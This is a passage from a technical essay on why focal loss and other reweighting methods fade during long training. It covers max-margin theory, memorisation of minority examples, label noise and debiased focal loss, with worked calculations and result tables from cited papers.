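By the same approximation, the size of the gradient is about (gamma + 1)e^(-(gamma + 1)z). The theorem covers any smooth, decreasing loss whose gradient approaches c·e^(-az) quickly enough at large margins, where a and c are positive constants. For focal loss, both equal gamma + 1. The theorem also requires that the gradient not vanish for badly misclassified examples, and under focal loss its size tends to 1 for those examples.

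Convexity isn't required, and focal loss isn't convex. At a gamma of 2, its gradient peaks at about 1.13 near a p_t of 0.06, then falls towards 1 for examples that are even more wrong.

For a linear classifier on separable data, gradient descent with small enough steps therefore converges to the same direction with focal loss as with cross-entropy, for any gamma.

Focal loss concentrates the gradient on hard examples much more strongly than cross-entropy does. If two well-classified examples differ in margin by 1, the harder one has about 2.7 times the gradient of the easier one under cross-entropy and about 20 times under focal loss with a gamma of 2. But focal loss with this gamma also makes the scores grow only a third as fast, and the differences between the support vectors' margins settle at a third of the size, so the two effects cancel out. In the earlier two-feature classifier, each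 counter-example eventually has 19 times the gradient of each majority example under either loss, which exactly offsets the majority's 19:1 advantage in numbers.

The result describes where training ends up after a very long time, and focal loss can still produce a different classifier after a practical number of steps, as it did with the two features. Soudry and colleagues also stress that their result is specific to gradient descent, and that adaptive methods such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each parameter, can lead to a different boundary. However, Byrd and Lipton saw the effect of class weights fade with Adam too.

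Less has been proved for deep networks. Xu and colleagues analysed networks without bias terms, trained with a penalty on large parameters that shrinks towards zero. They proved that the margin, measured relative to the size of the parameters, approaches its largest possible value however the examples are weighted. But two networks could conceivably reach the same margin using different features. The proof also assumes that the example weights stay away from zero, so it doesn't cover the focal factor.

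### Weights that change during training

The broadest claim against reweighting comes from Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. They consider any method that minimises a weighted average of the training losses, including methods that change the weights at every step:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^{(t)}\,\ell_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^{(t)} = 1$$

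Their argument is easiest to follow for a linear model that has more parameters than examples and is trained with squared error. Each update adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one set of parameters reachable through such updates fits every label. The example weights affect how the parameters change during training, but if the training error goes to zero, the parameters converge to that same set regardless of the weights.

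They demonstrated this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, and a linear model with 784 parameters. They trained it with ERM, with fixed weights that balanced the two digits, and with group DRO, a method that keeps shifting weight towards the group with the highest loss. In all three cases the training loss went to zero and the parameters converged to the same values. With so few images and so many parameters, the experiment illustrates the theorem but gives little evidence of how quickly this would happen in a realistic network.

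Zhai and colleagues prove that, for networks trained with squared error, the difference between the reweighted and ERM predictions shrinks to zero as the width increases. They also prove that, for linear classifiers trained with binary cross-entropy, reweighting leads to the maximum-margin boundary, as ERM does. Both results assume that each example's weight converges to a positive constant.

The raw focal factor does not meet this condition, because it goes to zero for every example the network fits. At a gamma of 2 and a p_t of 0.999, it is one millionth. Dividing each factor by the sum of all the factors helps only in some cases. In the two-feature classifier, every example is a support vector and the rescaled weights settle at positive values, with each counter-example weighing about seven times as much as each majority example. But if some examples lie farther from the boundary than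 others, their share of the weight still goes to zero. The rescaled weights also don't reflect the shrinking total gradient, which has the same effect as taking ever smaller steps.

So the theorem alone doesn't prove the result for focal loss. The derivation from Soudry's theorem fills that gap for linear classifiers, but not for wide networks. The proof also treats wide networks as nearly linear models whose features hardly change during training, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that such results might not carry over to ordinary networks. Their approximation breaks down for classification without a penalty on the parameters, because the parameters then grow without limit.

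The title of their paper is also too strong a description of practice. In the twelve-dataset benchmark, weighting the groups by size worked well on Waterbirds, at least under idealised model selection. The theorem concerns training that continues indefinitely without strong regularisation, but training for many useful models stops much sooner.

### What a network learns by memorising

A fading weight would do little harm if the maximum-margin boundary used the intended feature, as it does in the two-feature classifier. But that classifier cannot memorise individual examples. Suppose each example also has a detail that no other example shares, such as the pattern of branches behind the bird. The classifier now has a separate coefficient for each detail, and s is the detail's size relative to the shortcut.

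As before, let u be the intended feature's contribution to the score and v the shortcut's, with 950 majority examples and 50 counter-examples. The maximum-margin boundary minimises the sum of the squared coefficients while giving every training example a margin of at least 1. If the private details supply whatever margin the two shared features leave missing, that sum is

$$100u^2 + v^2 + \frac{950\,(1-u-v)^2 + 50\,(1-u+v)^2}{s^2}$$

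The factor of 100 appears because the intended feature's coefficient is ten times its contribution. The next table lists solutions to this equation, not experimental results. A positive score in the last column means the classifier gets a new counter-example right.

| Training examples | Size of private detail | Intended feature, u | Shortcut, v | Score on a new counter-example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
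| 950 majority, 50 counter-examples | no private detail | 1.00 | 0 | +1.00 |
| 950 majority, 50 counter-examples | 1 | 0.66 | 0.31 | +0.35 |
| 950 majority, 50 counter-examples | 3.2 | 0.17 | 0.74 | -0.58 |
| 50 majority, 50 counter-examples | 3.2 | 0.09 | 0 | +0.09 |

In the third row, the classifier gets every training example right but relies mainly on the shortcut. For a counter-example in the training set, the intended feature contributes 0.165 to the margin, the shortcut contributes -0.744, and the example's own private detail contributes 1.579, for a total of 1. The classifier has never seen the private detail of a new counter-example, so the shortcut outweighs the intended feature and the answer is wrong. Worst-group accuracy is therefore 100% on the training set and 0% on new examples. By the results above, training ends at this same boundary with cross-entropy, cross-entropy with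 any fixed positive weights, and focal loss with any gamma.

The second row shows that the classifier doesn't always rely on memorisation. When the private details are no larger than the shortcut, memorising 50 examples is harder than using the intended feature, and the classifier handles new counter-examples correctly.

Focal loss may even tilt training towards memorisation. Suppose the majority has a p_t of 0.95 and the counter-examples have 0.2, as in the earlier worked example, and private details have size 3.2. The next step under cross-entropy then raises a counter-example's margin about nine times as much through its own private detail as through the intended feature. With focal loss at a gamma of 2, the ratio rises to about 20, because majority examples also strengthen the intended feature and focal loss removes most of their gradient. The final boundary is still the same, but in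 this setting the extra weight on hard examples mostly teaches the network their private details.

### Larger networks can do worse on the minority

In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues found this kind of memorisation in image classifiers, even though they weighted every group equally. On CelebA, they trained the same network at different widths. The narrowest version had a worst-group error of 12.4% on the training set and 25.6% on the test set. As the networks became wider, the training error fell to zero but the worst-group test error rose above 60%. Average test error also fell, so anyone using that usual measure to choose a network would have preferred the wider ones.

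They found a smaller effect on Waterbirds with a simpler model that combined random features computed from a pretrained network. With 90 random features, its worst-group test error was 26.6%, while models large enough to fit every training image had an error of at least 42.4%. The groups with the highest test error were the smallest ones, blond men and waterbirds on land, which the large models had fitted perfectly during training.

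They used artificial data to test the role of the shortcut more directly. The harm from larger models disappeared when they replaced the shortcut with noise, and also when they made the majority and minority groups equal in size.

They argue that training favours solutions that memorise fewer examples. A classifier that uses the shortcut has to memorise only the minority. If the intended feature is noisy, a classifier that uses it has to memorise every example that the noise makes it get wrong, and in a large dataset these can far outnumber the minority. They prove a version of this for linear models when the minority makes up at most about 1 in 2,000 examples. A model with enough capacity to memorise then gets at least two thirds of its worst group wrong. In a similar setting, a model that can't memorise, trained with group weights, gets less than a quarter wrong. These conditions are extreme,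 but the image experiments show the same tendency with much larger minorities.

In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) isolate the effect of memorisation by training models on artificial data with and without example-specific details that can be memorised. The data had a shortcut that was right 90% of the time and was easier to learn than the intended feature. Without the details, a model trained with ERM learned the shortcut first but later switched to the intended feature, because it had no other way to fit the minority of examples where the shortcut was wrong. With the details, it memorised that minority and never switched. Once the training loss was close to zero, the gradient was too small for the model to learn much else.

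They also looked for memorisation in a network trained on Waterbirds. They measured it by how much the network's probability for a training image's label would fall if that image were left out of training. They approximated this drop because retraining the network without each image in turn would have taken a great deal of computation. The estimated drop was larger for images in the minority groups, which suggests that the network's predictions for those images depended more on having been trained on them.

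Memorisation isn't always harmful, however. In a regression task with noisy labels, Bayat and colleagues found that a model given weak example-specific details learned the true curve and used the details only to fit the noise. When they made the details ten times as strong, the model only partly learned the curve.

Focal loss computes p_t on the same examples the network trains on, so a memorised waterbird on land counts as solved, just like one the network has recognised. One could distinguish the two cases using a prediction from a model that had never trained on that image.

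### Ways to keep the weights in force

One remedy is to stop the network from fitting the training data so closely. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which adds the sum of the squared parameters to the loss, restored some of the effect of the class weights. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. This fits the theory, because an L2 penalty limits how large the scores can become, while dropout doesn't. Their residual networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network, also kept some effect of the class weights after 1,000 epochs. The effect disappeared without batch normalisation, and the reason is unclear.

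A penalty can't do much to preserve the effect of reweighting if it barely changes how well the model fits the training data. When Zhai and colleagues repeated their six-image experiment with a penalty of strength 0.1, the three methods still reached the same parameters. At a strength of 10, the methods gave different results, but none of them brought the training loss to zero. The researchers also prove a similar trade-off for wide networks trained with squared error. If the penalised model's training loss is still below a small ε, its predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most the order of √ε.

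The strength of the penalty therefore becomes part of the weighting scheme. Byrd and Lipton point out that it is strange to have to adjust an apparently unrelated setting to get the intended effect from an importance weight, and they know of no principled way to choose that setting.

Stopping early is another option. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, measured its effect on two image tasks and compared it with changing the loss itself. They argue that the weights fade because of the exponential tail of cross-entropy, and they replace that tail with a power of the margin:

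$$\ell(z) = \frac{1}{[z-(\beta-1)]^{\alpha}} \quad \text{for } z \ge \beta$$

The constant β sets where the new tail begins and α how quickly it falls. With this loss, a weight effectively rescales an example's margin, whereas with an exponential tail it only shifts it by a fixed amount. A rescaling doesn't become negligible as the margins grow. For linear classifiers, Wang and colleagues prove that the final direction does depend on the weights:

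$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\|\theta\|=1} \sum_{i} \frac{a_i}{m_i(\theta)^{\alpha}}$$

Here a_i is an example's weight and m_i(θ) is its margin, which must be positive. A larger weight gives the example a larger margin.

One of Wang and colleagues' tasks used 2% of the CelebA training set, with only 33 images in the smallest group. The other was to tell cats from dogs, with ten times as many cats as dogs in the training data. The weights balanced the groups or classes, and in the "stronger" setting they were raised to a power of 2 for CelebA and 1.5 for the animals. The table gives accuracy on balanced test sets, averaged over ten runs. "To the end" means training continued after the network had fitted every example.

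| Loss | Weights | CelebA, to the end | CelebA, stopped early | Cats and dogs, to the end | Cats and dogs, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | none | 79.6% | not reported | 60.5% | not reported |
| Cross-entropy | standard | 79.3% | 84.9% | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Cross-entropy | stronger | 78.7% | 85.1% | 57.4% | 61.2% |
| Polynomial tail | none | 78.5% | not reported | 56.4% | not reported |
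| Polynomial tail | standard | 80.7% | 84.0% | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| Polynomial tail | stronger | 82.7% | 85.9% | 63.0% | 63.5% |

The weights gave no benefit with cross-entropy when training ran to the end. They helped on both tasks when the loss had a polynomial tail, and stronger weights helped more. But on CelebA, stopping early improved weighted cross-entropy by 5.6 points, more than switching to the polynomial-tailed loss did. Combining early stopping with that loss gave the highest accuracy on each task, though only by a small margin.

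A tuned version of the polynomial loss raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 43.1% with weighted cross-entropy to 53.3%, but the network still misclassified nearly half of the examples in that group.

A focal factor makes the tail of the loss decay faster, the opposite of what the polynomial loss does. At a margin of 10, the gradient is about 0.00005 under cross-entropy, 0.01 under the polynomial loss with α and β both equal to 1, and around 3 × 10^(-13) under focal loss with a gamma of 2. If the weights fade because of the exponential tail, adding a focal factor can't prevent it.

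Early stopping and strong regularisation could in principle preserve some of focal loss's effect, because p_t would still differ between the majority and the counter-examples when training ended. None of these experiments tested that. The closest evidence comes from a language-inference comparison by Rajič and colleagues, in which focal loss's advantage on HANS nearly disappeared when they trained without early stopping.

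Unlike weighting, discarding majority examples changes which examples the network has to fit. In the last row of the private-detail table, keeping only 50 majority examples removes the shortcut from the final boundary altogether, which no set of positive weights could do. Similarly, in Byrd and Lipton's networks, removing images from one class changed the predictions, but weighting the loss to compensate did not change them back.

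Sagawa and colleagues found that large networks benefited greatly from this approach. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the data had a worst-group test error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all of the data with group weights. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%. In Wang and colleagues' smaller version of CelebA, balancing the groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 72.1%, compared with 53.3% for the polynomial loss, although the balanced result varied a lot between runs. However, choosing which examples to discard requires group labels, which focal loss was meant to make unnecessary.

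## What happens when the hard examples are not counter-examples?

A training example can have a low p_t without being a counter-example. Its label may be wrong, the input may be ambiguous, or the example may follow the shortcut and still be difficult. Some datasets also contain hardly any counter-examples for focal loss to upweight.

### Wrong labels

If an annotator labels a landbird on land as a waterbird, a network that relies on the background gives that label a low probability, just as it would for a real waterbird on land. The Waterbirds dataset has so few real waterbirds on land that these errors could easily outnumber them. If a random 1% of its training labels were wrong, about 35 landbirds on land would be labelled "waterbird", compared with 55 correctly labelled waterbirds on land. At 10%, there would be about 350 of these errors and only 50 real counter-examples.

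Lin and colleagues noted that focal loss does the opposite of a robust loss, and Rajič and colleagues warn that it could be counterproductive on noisy data. To see how large the effect could be, suppose we add 20 mislabelled majority examples to the earlier made-up training set of 950 majority examples and 50 counter-examples. The correctly labelled majority examples have a p_t of 0.95, and the mislabelled ones have a p_t of 0.05. The table gives each group's share of the summed gradient size at a gamma of 2, before and after the network learns to classify the counter-examples. These shares are calculated from the gradient formula, not measured in an experiment.

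| Counter-example p_t | Loss | Majority | Counter-examples | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Cross-entropy | 45% | 38% | 18% |
| 0.2 | Focal loss | 0.5% | 67% | 33% |
| 0.9 | Cross-entropy | 66% | 7% | 27% |
| 0.9 | Focal loss | 1.5% | 0.6% | 98% |

The wrong labels make up only 2% of the data. Focal loss barely increases their weight relative to the counter-examples. In the second row, one wrong label has 1.22 times the gradient of one counter-example, compared with 1.19 times under cross-entropy. The wrong labels' share of the total gradient rises because focal loss removes nearly all of the majority's gradient, which would otherwise offset theirs. The problem also gets worse as focal loss works, because counter-examples become easy once the network uses the intended feature, while wrong labels stay hard.

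In the linear two-feature classifier, a landbird on land labelled "waterbird" pushes both coefficients down, because the bird and the background both contradict the label. In the last row of the table, under focal loss, the correctly labelled examples push the intended feature's coefficient up with a total gradient of 0.5, and the wrongly labelled ones push it down with 22.6, so the next step would weaken the intended feature. Under cross-entropy the totals are 52.5 and 19, so the next step would strengthen it. In a classifier this simple, the main effect may just be lower confidence, but a network that can memorise may fit the wrong labels instead.

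### Measurements under controlled noise

*Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) compares focal loss with many other losses on data with known amounts of label noise. One of them is generalised cross-entropy, a robust loss that gives much less influence to examples with a very low p_t. The table shows test accuracy for three of the losses. CIFAR-10N contains the CIFAR-10 images, each with three new labels from paid annotators, and WebVision contains photographs collected from the web.

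| Training labels | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | Generalised cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 90.4% | 89.9% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% random errors | 74.8% | 74.1% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% random errors | 58.1% | 57.4% | 82.3% |
| CIFAR-10N, one annotator | 78.8% | 78.6% | 85.5% |
| CIFAR-10N, vote of three annotators | 85.1% | 84.3% | 87.3% |
| WebVision | 65.5% | 66.6% | 69.9% |

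Focal loss stayed within about a percentage point of cross-entropy throughout. It led on WebVision, but when the same networks classified a cleaner set of photographs, it scored 61.0% and cross-entropy scored 61.4%. On CIFAR-100 with 50% label noise, *LiLAW* (2025) reports accuracies of 75.2% for cross-entropy and 75.3% for focal loss, though both figures include that paper's own reweighting.

These differences are far smaller than we would expect from the gradient shares, probably because a large network eventually fits the wrong labels under either loss. *Planning to Learn* (2026) tracked this under cross-entropy on handwritten digits with 30% of the labels flipped. The average probability of the flipped labels dipped early in training, then rose for the rest of it as the network memorised them. Counter-examples followed much the same course in Nam and colleagues' experiments, so a low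 p_t early in training doesn't distinguish counter-examples from mislabelled examples.

The image datasets in these comparisons have no deliberate shortcut, and the scores are averages over all test images. The results therefore count against the idea that focal loss is especially harmful on noisy data in general, but they can't rule out harm to a small minority group.

A different measure gives mixed results for focal loss. In *Hard Samples, Bad Labels*, Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025) used trained networks to find the wrong labels in a dataset, which works only if the networks haven't fitted those labels too closely. They scored each loss by F1, which is high when a method flags most of the errors and raises few false alarms. With 40% of the labels wrong, focal loss with a gamma of 2 scored 0.963 on handwritten digits, below cross-entropy's 0.973, and 0.801 on CIFAR-10, above cross-entropy's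 0.769. A loss that ignores examples with a very low p_t scored 0.988 on the digits and 0.912 on CIFAR-10.

### Noise together with a shortcut

The most relevant recent experiment, in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026), adds random label errors to Waterbirds and CelebA. It doesn't test focal loss, but it does test AFR, which trains a network normally and then retrains its last layer with more weight on high-loss examples, and group DRO, which sets its weights from each group's loss. The paper's own method, POTER, doesn't use the loss to set its weights. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

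| Dataset | Method | No added errors | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 52.9% |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| Waterbirds | POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |
| CelebA | AFR | 80.9% | 69.4% | 67.7% | 58.8% |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 89.3% | 66.9% | 59.5% | 54.8% |
| CelebA | POTER | 90.4% | 87.6% | 82.8% | 78.2% |

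With 10% noise, AFR lost 30 points on Waterbirds and POTER lost 1.5. The comparison doesn't include ERM results at each noise level, so it doesn't show how much of AFR's drop came from the weights and how much from simply training on wrong labels. POTER's results show that such noise doesn't have to ruin performance on the minority.

POTER uses a small validation set with correct labels and known groups. It compares each training image with minority-group validation images that have the same label, and gives more weight to training images that resemble them. A landbird on land mislabeled "waterbird" looks little like the real waterbirds on land, so it receives a low weight. This protection therefore depends on the kind of annotation that focal loss is meant to avoid.

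Jo and colleagues also put errors only in the minority groups, which creates the opposite problem for focal loss. A waterbird on land with the label "landbird" fits the shortcut, so the network gives it a high p_t and the focal factor shrinks its loss to almost nothing. If 60% of that group had wrong labels, about 34 of its 56 images would support the shortcut and 22 would contradict it. Under this kind of noise, a method that corrects labels using similar images fell from 88.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with 10% of the minority labels wrong to 7.5% with 60% wrong. POTER still reached 78.3% at 60%.

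In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) compared ERM under noise with two loss-based weighting methods: CVaR, which trains only on the examples with the highest losses, such as the worst 20%, and a gentler variant of it. Like focal loss, CVaR emphasizes high-loss examples, but it uses a sharp cutoff instead of a smooth curve. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, both methods were less accurate than ERM, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training.

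They then trained a network with ERM, removed the 200 training examples with the highest loss, and repeated this until 1,000 of the 5,049 were gone. Both loss-based methods became accurate and stable on the remaining data. This alone is weak evidence about errors, because it shows only that the high-loss examples caused trouble. *Contextures* (2025), which returns to the experiment, acknowledges that not all of those examples were outliers. Zhai and colleagues got a more informative result by flipping 20% of the labels in the cleaned data, which made ERM only slightly worse but made both loss-based methods much worse and unstable again.

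### Dropping the hardest examples

If the hardest examples are mostly errors, a method could ignore them and give extra weight to the next hardest. DORO does this within each training batch. It sorts the examples by loss, drops the small share with the highest loss, and applies CVaR or its variant to the rest.

On CelebA, worst-case accuracy across 16 groups was 53.9% with ERM, 66.4% with CVaR and 72.2% with CVaR plus DORO. On the toxic comments in CivilComments, the figures were 64.6%, 63.9% and 68.0%. The gentler variant improved by only 0.6 points on CelebA. Zhai and colleagues used group labels on validation data to choose the settings and the final model, and found it very hard to choose well without them.

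In one series of CelebA runs, worst-case accuracy rose and then fell as DORO dropped a larger share of each batch, peaking at 0.5%. Zhai and colleagues suspect that this is close to the true error rate in the dataset. Blond men make up only 0.85% of the CelebA training images, so a rule that dropped the hardest 1% could in principle remove all of them, and a method that uses only the loss could not detect this.

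Pellegrino and colleagues studied a simpler rule that sets the loss to zero whenever p_t is at or below a cutoff. Their best cutoffs ranged from 0.005 to 0.1 and were generally higher when more labels were wrong. They train with ordinary cross-entropy first, because an untrained network gives many correct labels a low probability. This initial period could do damage when there is a strong shortcut. In the two-feature classifier, cross-entropy had pushed the counter-examples down to a p_t of 0.06 after 100 steps. A cutoff of 0.1 would then remove all of them from the training loss permanently, because with nothing opposing the shortcut, their p_t would only fall further.

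They also tested a mirror image of focal loss, which multiplies cross-entropy by p_t^gamma. Its slope changes sign at

$$p_t = e^{-1/\gamma}$$

Below that point, training pushes the network away from the label. When this exponent is 0.5, that point is about 0.14, so the same counter-examples would teach the network to follow the shortcut more closely.

Generalised cross-entropy avoids a hard cutoff. Its gradient with respect to the score has size p_t^q(1 - p_t), with q usually set to 0.7. In the first stage of the worked example, this reduces the wrong labels' share of the gradient from 18% under cross-entropy to about 4%, but it also reduces the counter-examples' share from 38% to 21%. A loss that depends only on p_t can't reduce the influence of wrong labels without also reducing that of counter-examples with the same p_t.

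Another option is to look for errors using something other than the loss. Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, modified Just Train Twice, which trains a network once, then trains again with more weight on the training examples it misclassified. Before the second training, they removed misclassified examples whose internal representations in the network lay unusually far from their class average. They measured worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI and on FEVER, where a model judges whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. Negation words act as a shortcut in both datasets.

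| Dataset | ERM | Just Train Twice | With outliers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 72.0% | 75.5% | 77.3% |
| FEVER | 48.6% | 50.5% | 50.2% |

Removing the outliers helped on MultiNLI but not on FEVER. Chen and colleagues then read 100 randomly chosen outliers from each dataset and found 24 annotation errors in FEVER and 10 in MultiNLI. Similar samples of ordinary examples had 1 and 4 errors, respectively. Errors were more common among the outliers, but at least three quarters of the outliers they read had correct labels.

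The filter also removed examples unevenly. In FEVER, the outliers were concentrated among supported claims, the class that contains the worst group, and that group didn't improve. In MultiNLI, few or no outliers came from the worst group, and that group improved. Two datasets are too few to establish a pattern, but this is what one would expect if the filter sometimes discards the counter-examples the second training needs.

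### Ambiguous inputs

Some inputs don't contain enough information to determine their label. A branch may hide the part of the bird that would identify it, or careful readers may disagree about whether one sentence entails another. If such inputs carry each of two labels half the time, a network can't do better than a p_t of 0.5 without memorising them.

Ambiguous inputs matter most late in training. For example, in a dataset with 50 ambiguous inputs and 50 counter-examples, and with a gamma of 2, the counter-examples supply about three times as much gradient as the ambiguous inputs while the counter-examples have a p_t of 0.2. Once the counter-examples reach 0.9, the ambiguous inputs supply about 100 times as much gradient as the counter-examples, compared with five times under cross-entropy.

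This may do less harm than the same gradient from wrong labels. Similar inputs with opposite labels push the network's score in opposite directions, so much of their effect cancels and the prediction stays near 50%. The danger is again memorisation, since the network can fit both labels if it learns an irrelevant detail that distinguishes the inputs.

The CIFAR-10N results come closest to measuring this, because people presumably mislabel confusing images more often. Focal loss gave no benefit there. Replacing a single annotator's label with the vote of three raised accuracy by about six points under both cross-entropy and focal loss. With the single annotator's labels, switching from cross-entropy to generalised cross-entropy raised accuracy by about as much, so a robust loss could replace some of the extra annotation.

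A low p_t doesn't show whether the input is ambiguous or the network lacks the right feature. To a classifier that uses only the background, every photograph in Waterbirds is somewhat ambiguous, including those in which a person can see the bird clearly. More training on these clear photographs might teach the network something about birds, but more training on photographs where a branch hides the bird probably won't.

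### Difficult examples that follow the shortcut

A waterbird on water can also be hard to classify, perhaps because the photograph is dark or the bird is tiny. There can be many such examples because the majority is so large. If the shortcut works on 95% of the data and 5% of those examples are hard, these hard examples are nearly as numerous as the counter-examples.

Whether extra weight on hard examples helps depends on why they are hard. Jo and colleagues show a waterbird in front of a background that is part water and part land. POTER gives this example more weight than a waterbird on open water, which seems sensible, since the background is little help in identifying the bird and the network has to use the bird itself. But suppose the background is all water and hard to make out. The network could then raise p_t by getting better at recognising water. Focal loss would give this example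 extra weight too, and would strengthen the shortcut.

In their work on SPARE, Yang and colleagues point out another problem with methods that identify the minority by its loss or by misclassification. These methods often mistake minority examples for majority ones and then need very large weights on the few they do find. These weights can magnify a weaker shortcut within that small set. For instance, if most of the waterbirds on land faced left, weighting them heavily could teach the network to associate facing left with waterbirds.

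### Too few counter-examples, or none

In theory, focal loss could give even MultiNLI's roughly 250 counter-examples to the HANS rules a substantial influence on training. If each had a p_t of 0.05 and each of the other roughly 433,000 pairs had a p_t of 0.95, the counter-examples would contribute about 1% of the summed gradient size under cross-entropy and 64% under focal loss with a gamma of 2.

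But some of the other pairs are hard too. BERT trained with cross-entropy misclassified 16% of the MultiNLI test pairs. If 1% of the training pairs were as hard as the counter-examples, that would be over 4,000 pairs, about 17 for every counter-example. Focal loss would then give most of the extra weight to pairs that have nothing to do with word overlap. This may partly explain why focal loss taught BERT so little about sentence structure, while adding 1,000 HANS pairs to the training data worked so well with cross-entropy.

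Yang and colleagues prove a related result about the early training of a two-layer network. They measure how noisy each feature is relative to its size, with R_s for the shortcut and R_c for the intended feature. When the minority is very small, the intended feature's contribution to the output on majority examples is at most about

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,R_s}{R_c}$$

plus terms that shrink as the minority's share falls and the number of input dimensions grows. If the shortcut is ten times cleaner than the intended feature, that contribution is at most about 0.14, where the target output is 1. The network barely uses the intended feature, even though it is the better guide to the label.

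With no counter-examples at all, as in the stars-and-moons task, reweighting can't help even in principle. Suppose one classifier uses only the shortcut and another uses only the intended feature, and that both give the same probabilities on every training example. Call them h_s and h_c. For any set of weights w_i,

$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell\bigl(h_s(x_i),y_i\bigr) = \sum_i w_i\,\ell\bigl(h_c(x_i),y_i\bigr)$$

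The two sums match term by term, so no choice of weights can make one smaller than the other. The focal factor doesn't change this, because it depends only on p_t, which is the same for both classifiers. Importance weighting also fails, because it would have to divide by the share of counter-examples in the training data, which is zero.

Training will still favour one of the two features, usually the easier one. In the two-feature classifier without counter-examples, each step changes the contributions by

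$$\Delta v = G(u+v), \qquad \Delta u = 0.01\,G(u+v)$$

The shortcut's contribution is therefore 100 times that of the intended feature for any value of gamma, so the classifier gets every new counter-example wrong. A different loss changes G, and so how fast both contributions grow, but not their ratio.

The most direct source of the missing information is new data in which the cues disagree. Someone who already suspects the shortcut can create such data, for instance by pasting a bird onto a different background and keeping its label. That requires knowing that the background is irrelevant to the label, which the original dataset can't establish.

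Rajič and colleagues describe two approaches for cases where nobody knows the shortcut in advance. One trains several classifiers that fit the data in different ways, then uses a little extra supervision to choose among them. The other trains a group of classifiers to agree on the training data but disagree on unfamiliar inputs, and uses their disagreements to find which new inputs would be worth labelling. If one classifier has learned backgrounds and another has learned birds, a single correctly labelled photograph of a gull in a forest is enough to tell which is which. A person has to supply that label because the original training labels fit both classifiers.

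## Does it help to take the weights from a separate biased model?

Plain focal loss computes each example's weight from the confidence of the network it is training, so a counter-example's weight falls almost to zero once that network has learned or memorised it. A second network that relies on the shortcut would keep getting that example wrong, so weights based on its confidence could last longer.

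Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, turned this idea into *debiased focal loss*. Let b be the probability that the second network, the *bias model*, gives to an example's training label. The main model's loss is then

$$\mathrm{DFL} = -(1-b)^{\gamma}\,\log p_t$$

The only change from plain focal loss is that b replaces p_t inside the factor. A gamma of 0 still gives cross-entropy.

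One must first identify the shortcut and build a bias model that relies on it. In language inference, for instance, the bias model might read only the hypothesis, which is enough to pick up cues such as negation words. The bias model trains with cross-entropy alongside the main model, but its loss doesn't update any part of the network that the two share. After training, one discards the bias model.

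### The effect on the gradient and the best prediction

The factor in debiased focal loss doesn't depend on the main model's parameters, so the gradient with respect to the main model's score has only one term, of size (1 - b)^gamma × (1 - p_t). Suppose a bias model that sees only the background assigns a probability of 0.05 to the correct label for a photograph of a waterbird on land. The table gives values for that photograph as the main model learns it, calculated from the formulas with a gamma of 2.

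| Main model's p_t | Cross-entropy gradient | Plain focal gradient | Debiased focal gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.0029 | 0.090 |

When the main model's p_t is 0.2, the two focal losses give the photograph similar gradients, but at 0.9 the gradient from debiased focal loss is about 31 times larger than the one from plain focal loss. The debiased gradient still shrinks as the main model improves, but only as fast as it would under cross-entropy. Once the bias model stops changing, the weights it gives to examples are fixed and positive, so their influence can still fade if the main model trains long enough to fit every example.

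Debiased focal loss can also change decisions that plain focal loss can't. With plain focal loss, the shortcut-only classifier lost confidence but kept following the background for any gamma. Suppose now that the shortcut is right with probability λ and that the bias model has learned exactly that, so b is λ on majority examples and 1 - λ on counter-examples. With two labels, the best prediction q for a main model that can use only the shortcut satisfies

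$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = (1-\gamma)\,\log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$$

At a gamma of 1, q is 0.5 and the shortcut is useless. With 950 majority examples, 50 counter-examples and a λ of 0.95, the weights add up to 950 × 0.05 = 47.5 for the majority and 50 × 0.95 = 47.5 for the minority, the same balance that group labels would give. At a gamma of 2, q falls to 0.05, so the classifier would reverse the shortcut and call a bird on water a landbird. A main model that also receives the bird as input can do better by using the bird itself, but a gamma above 1 may still teach it the reversed shortcut.

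Wrong labels remain a problem, because a bias model also gives a low b to a landbird on land labelled "waterbird". In the earlier example with 20 such errors, once the main model had learned the counter-examples, plain focal loss gave the mislabelled images 98% of the summed gradient and the counter-examples 0.6%. Debiased focal loss would give the mislabelled images 79% and the counter-examples 21%.

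### Results with a known shortcut

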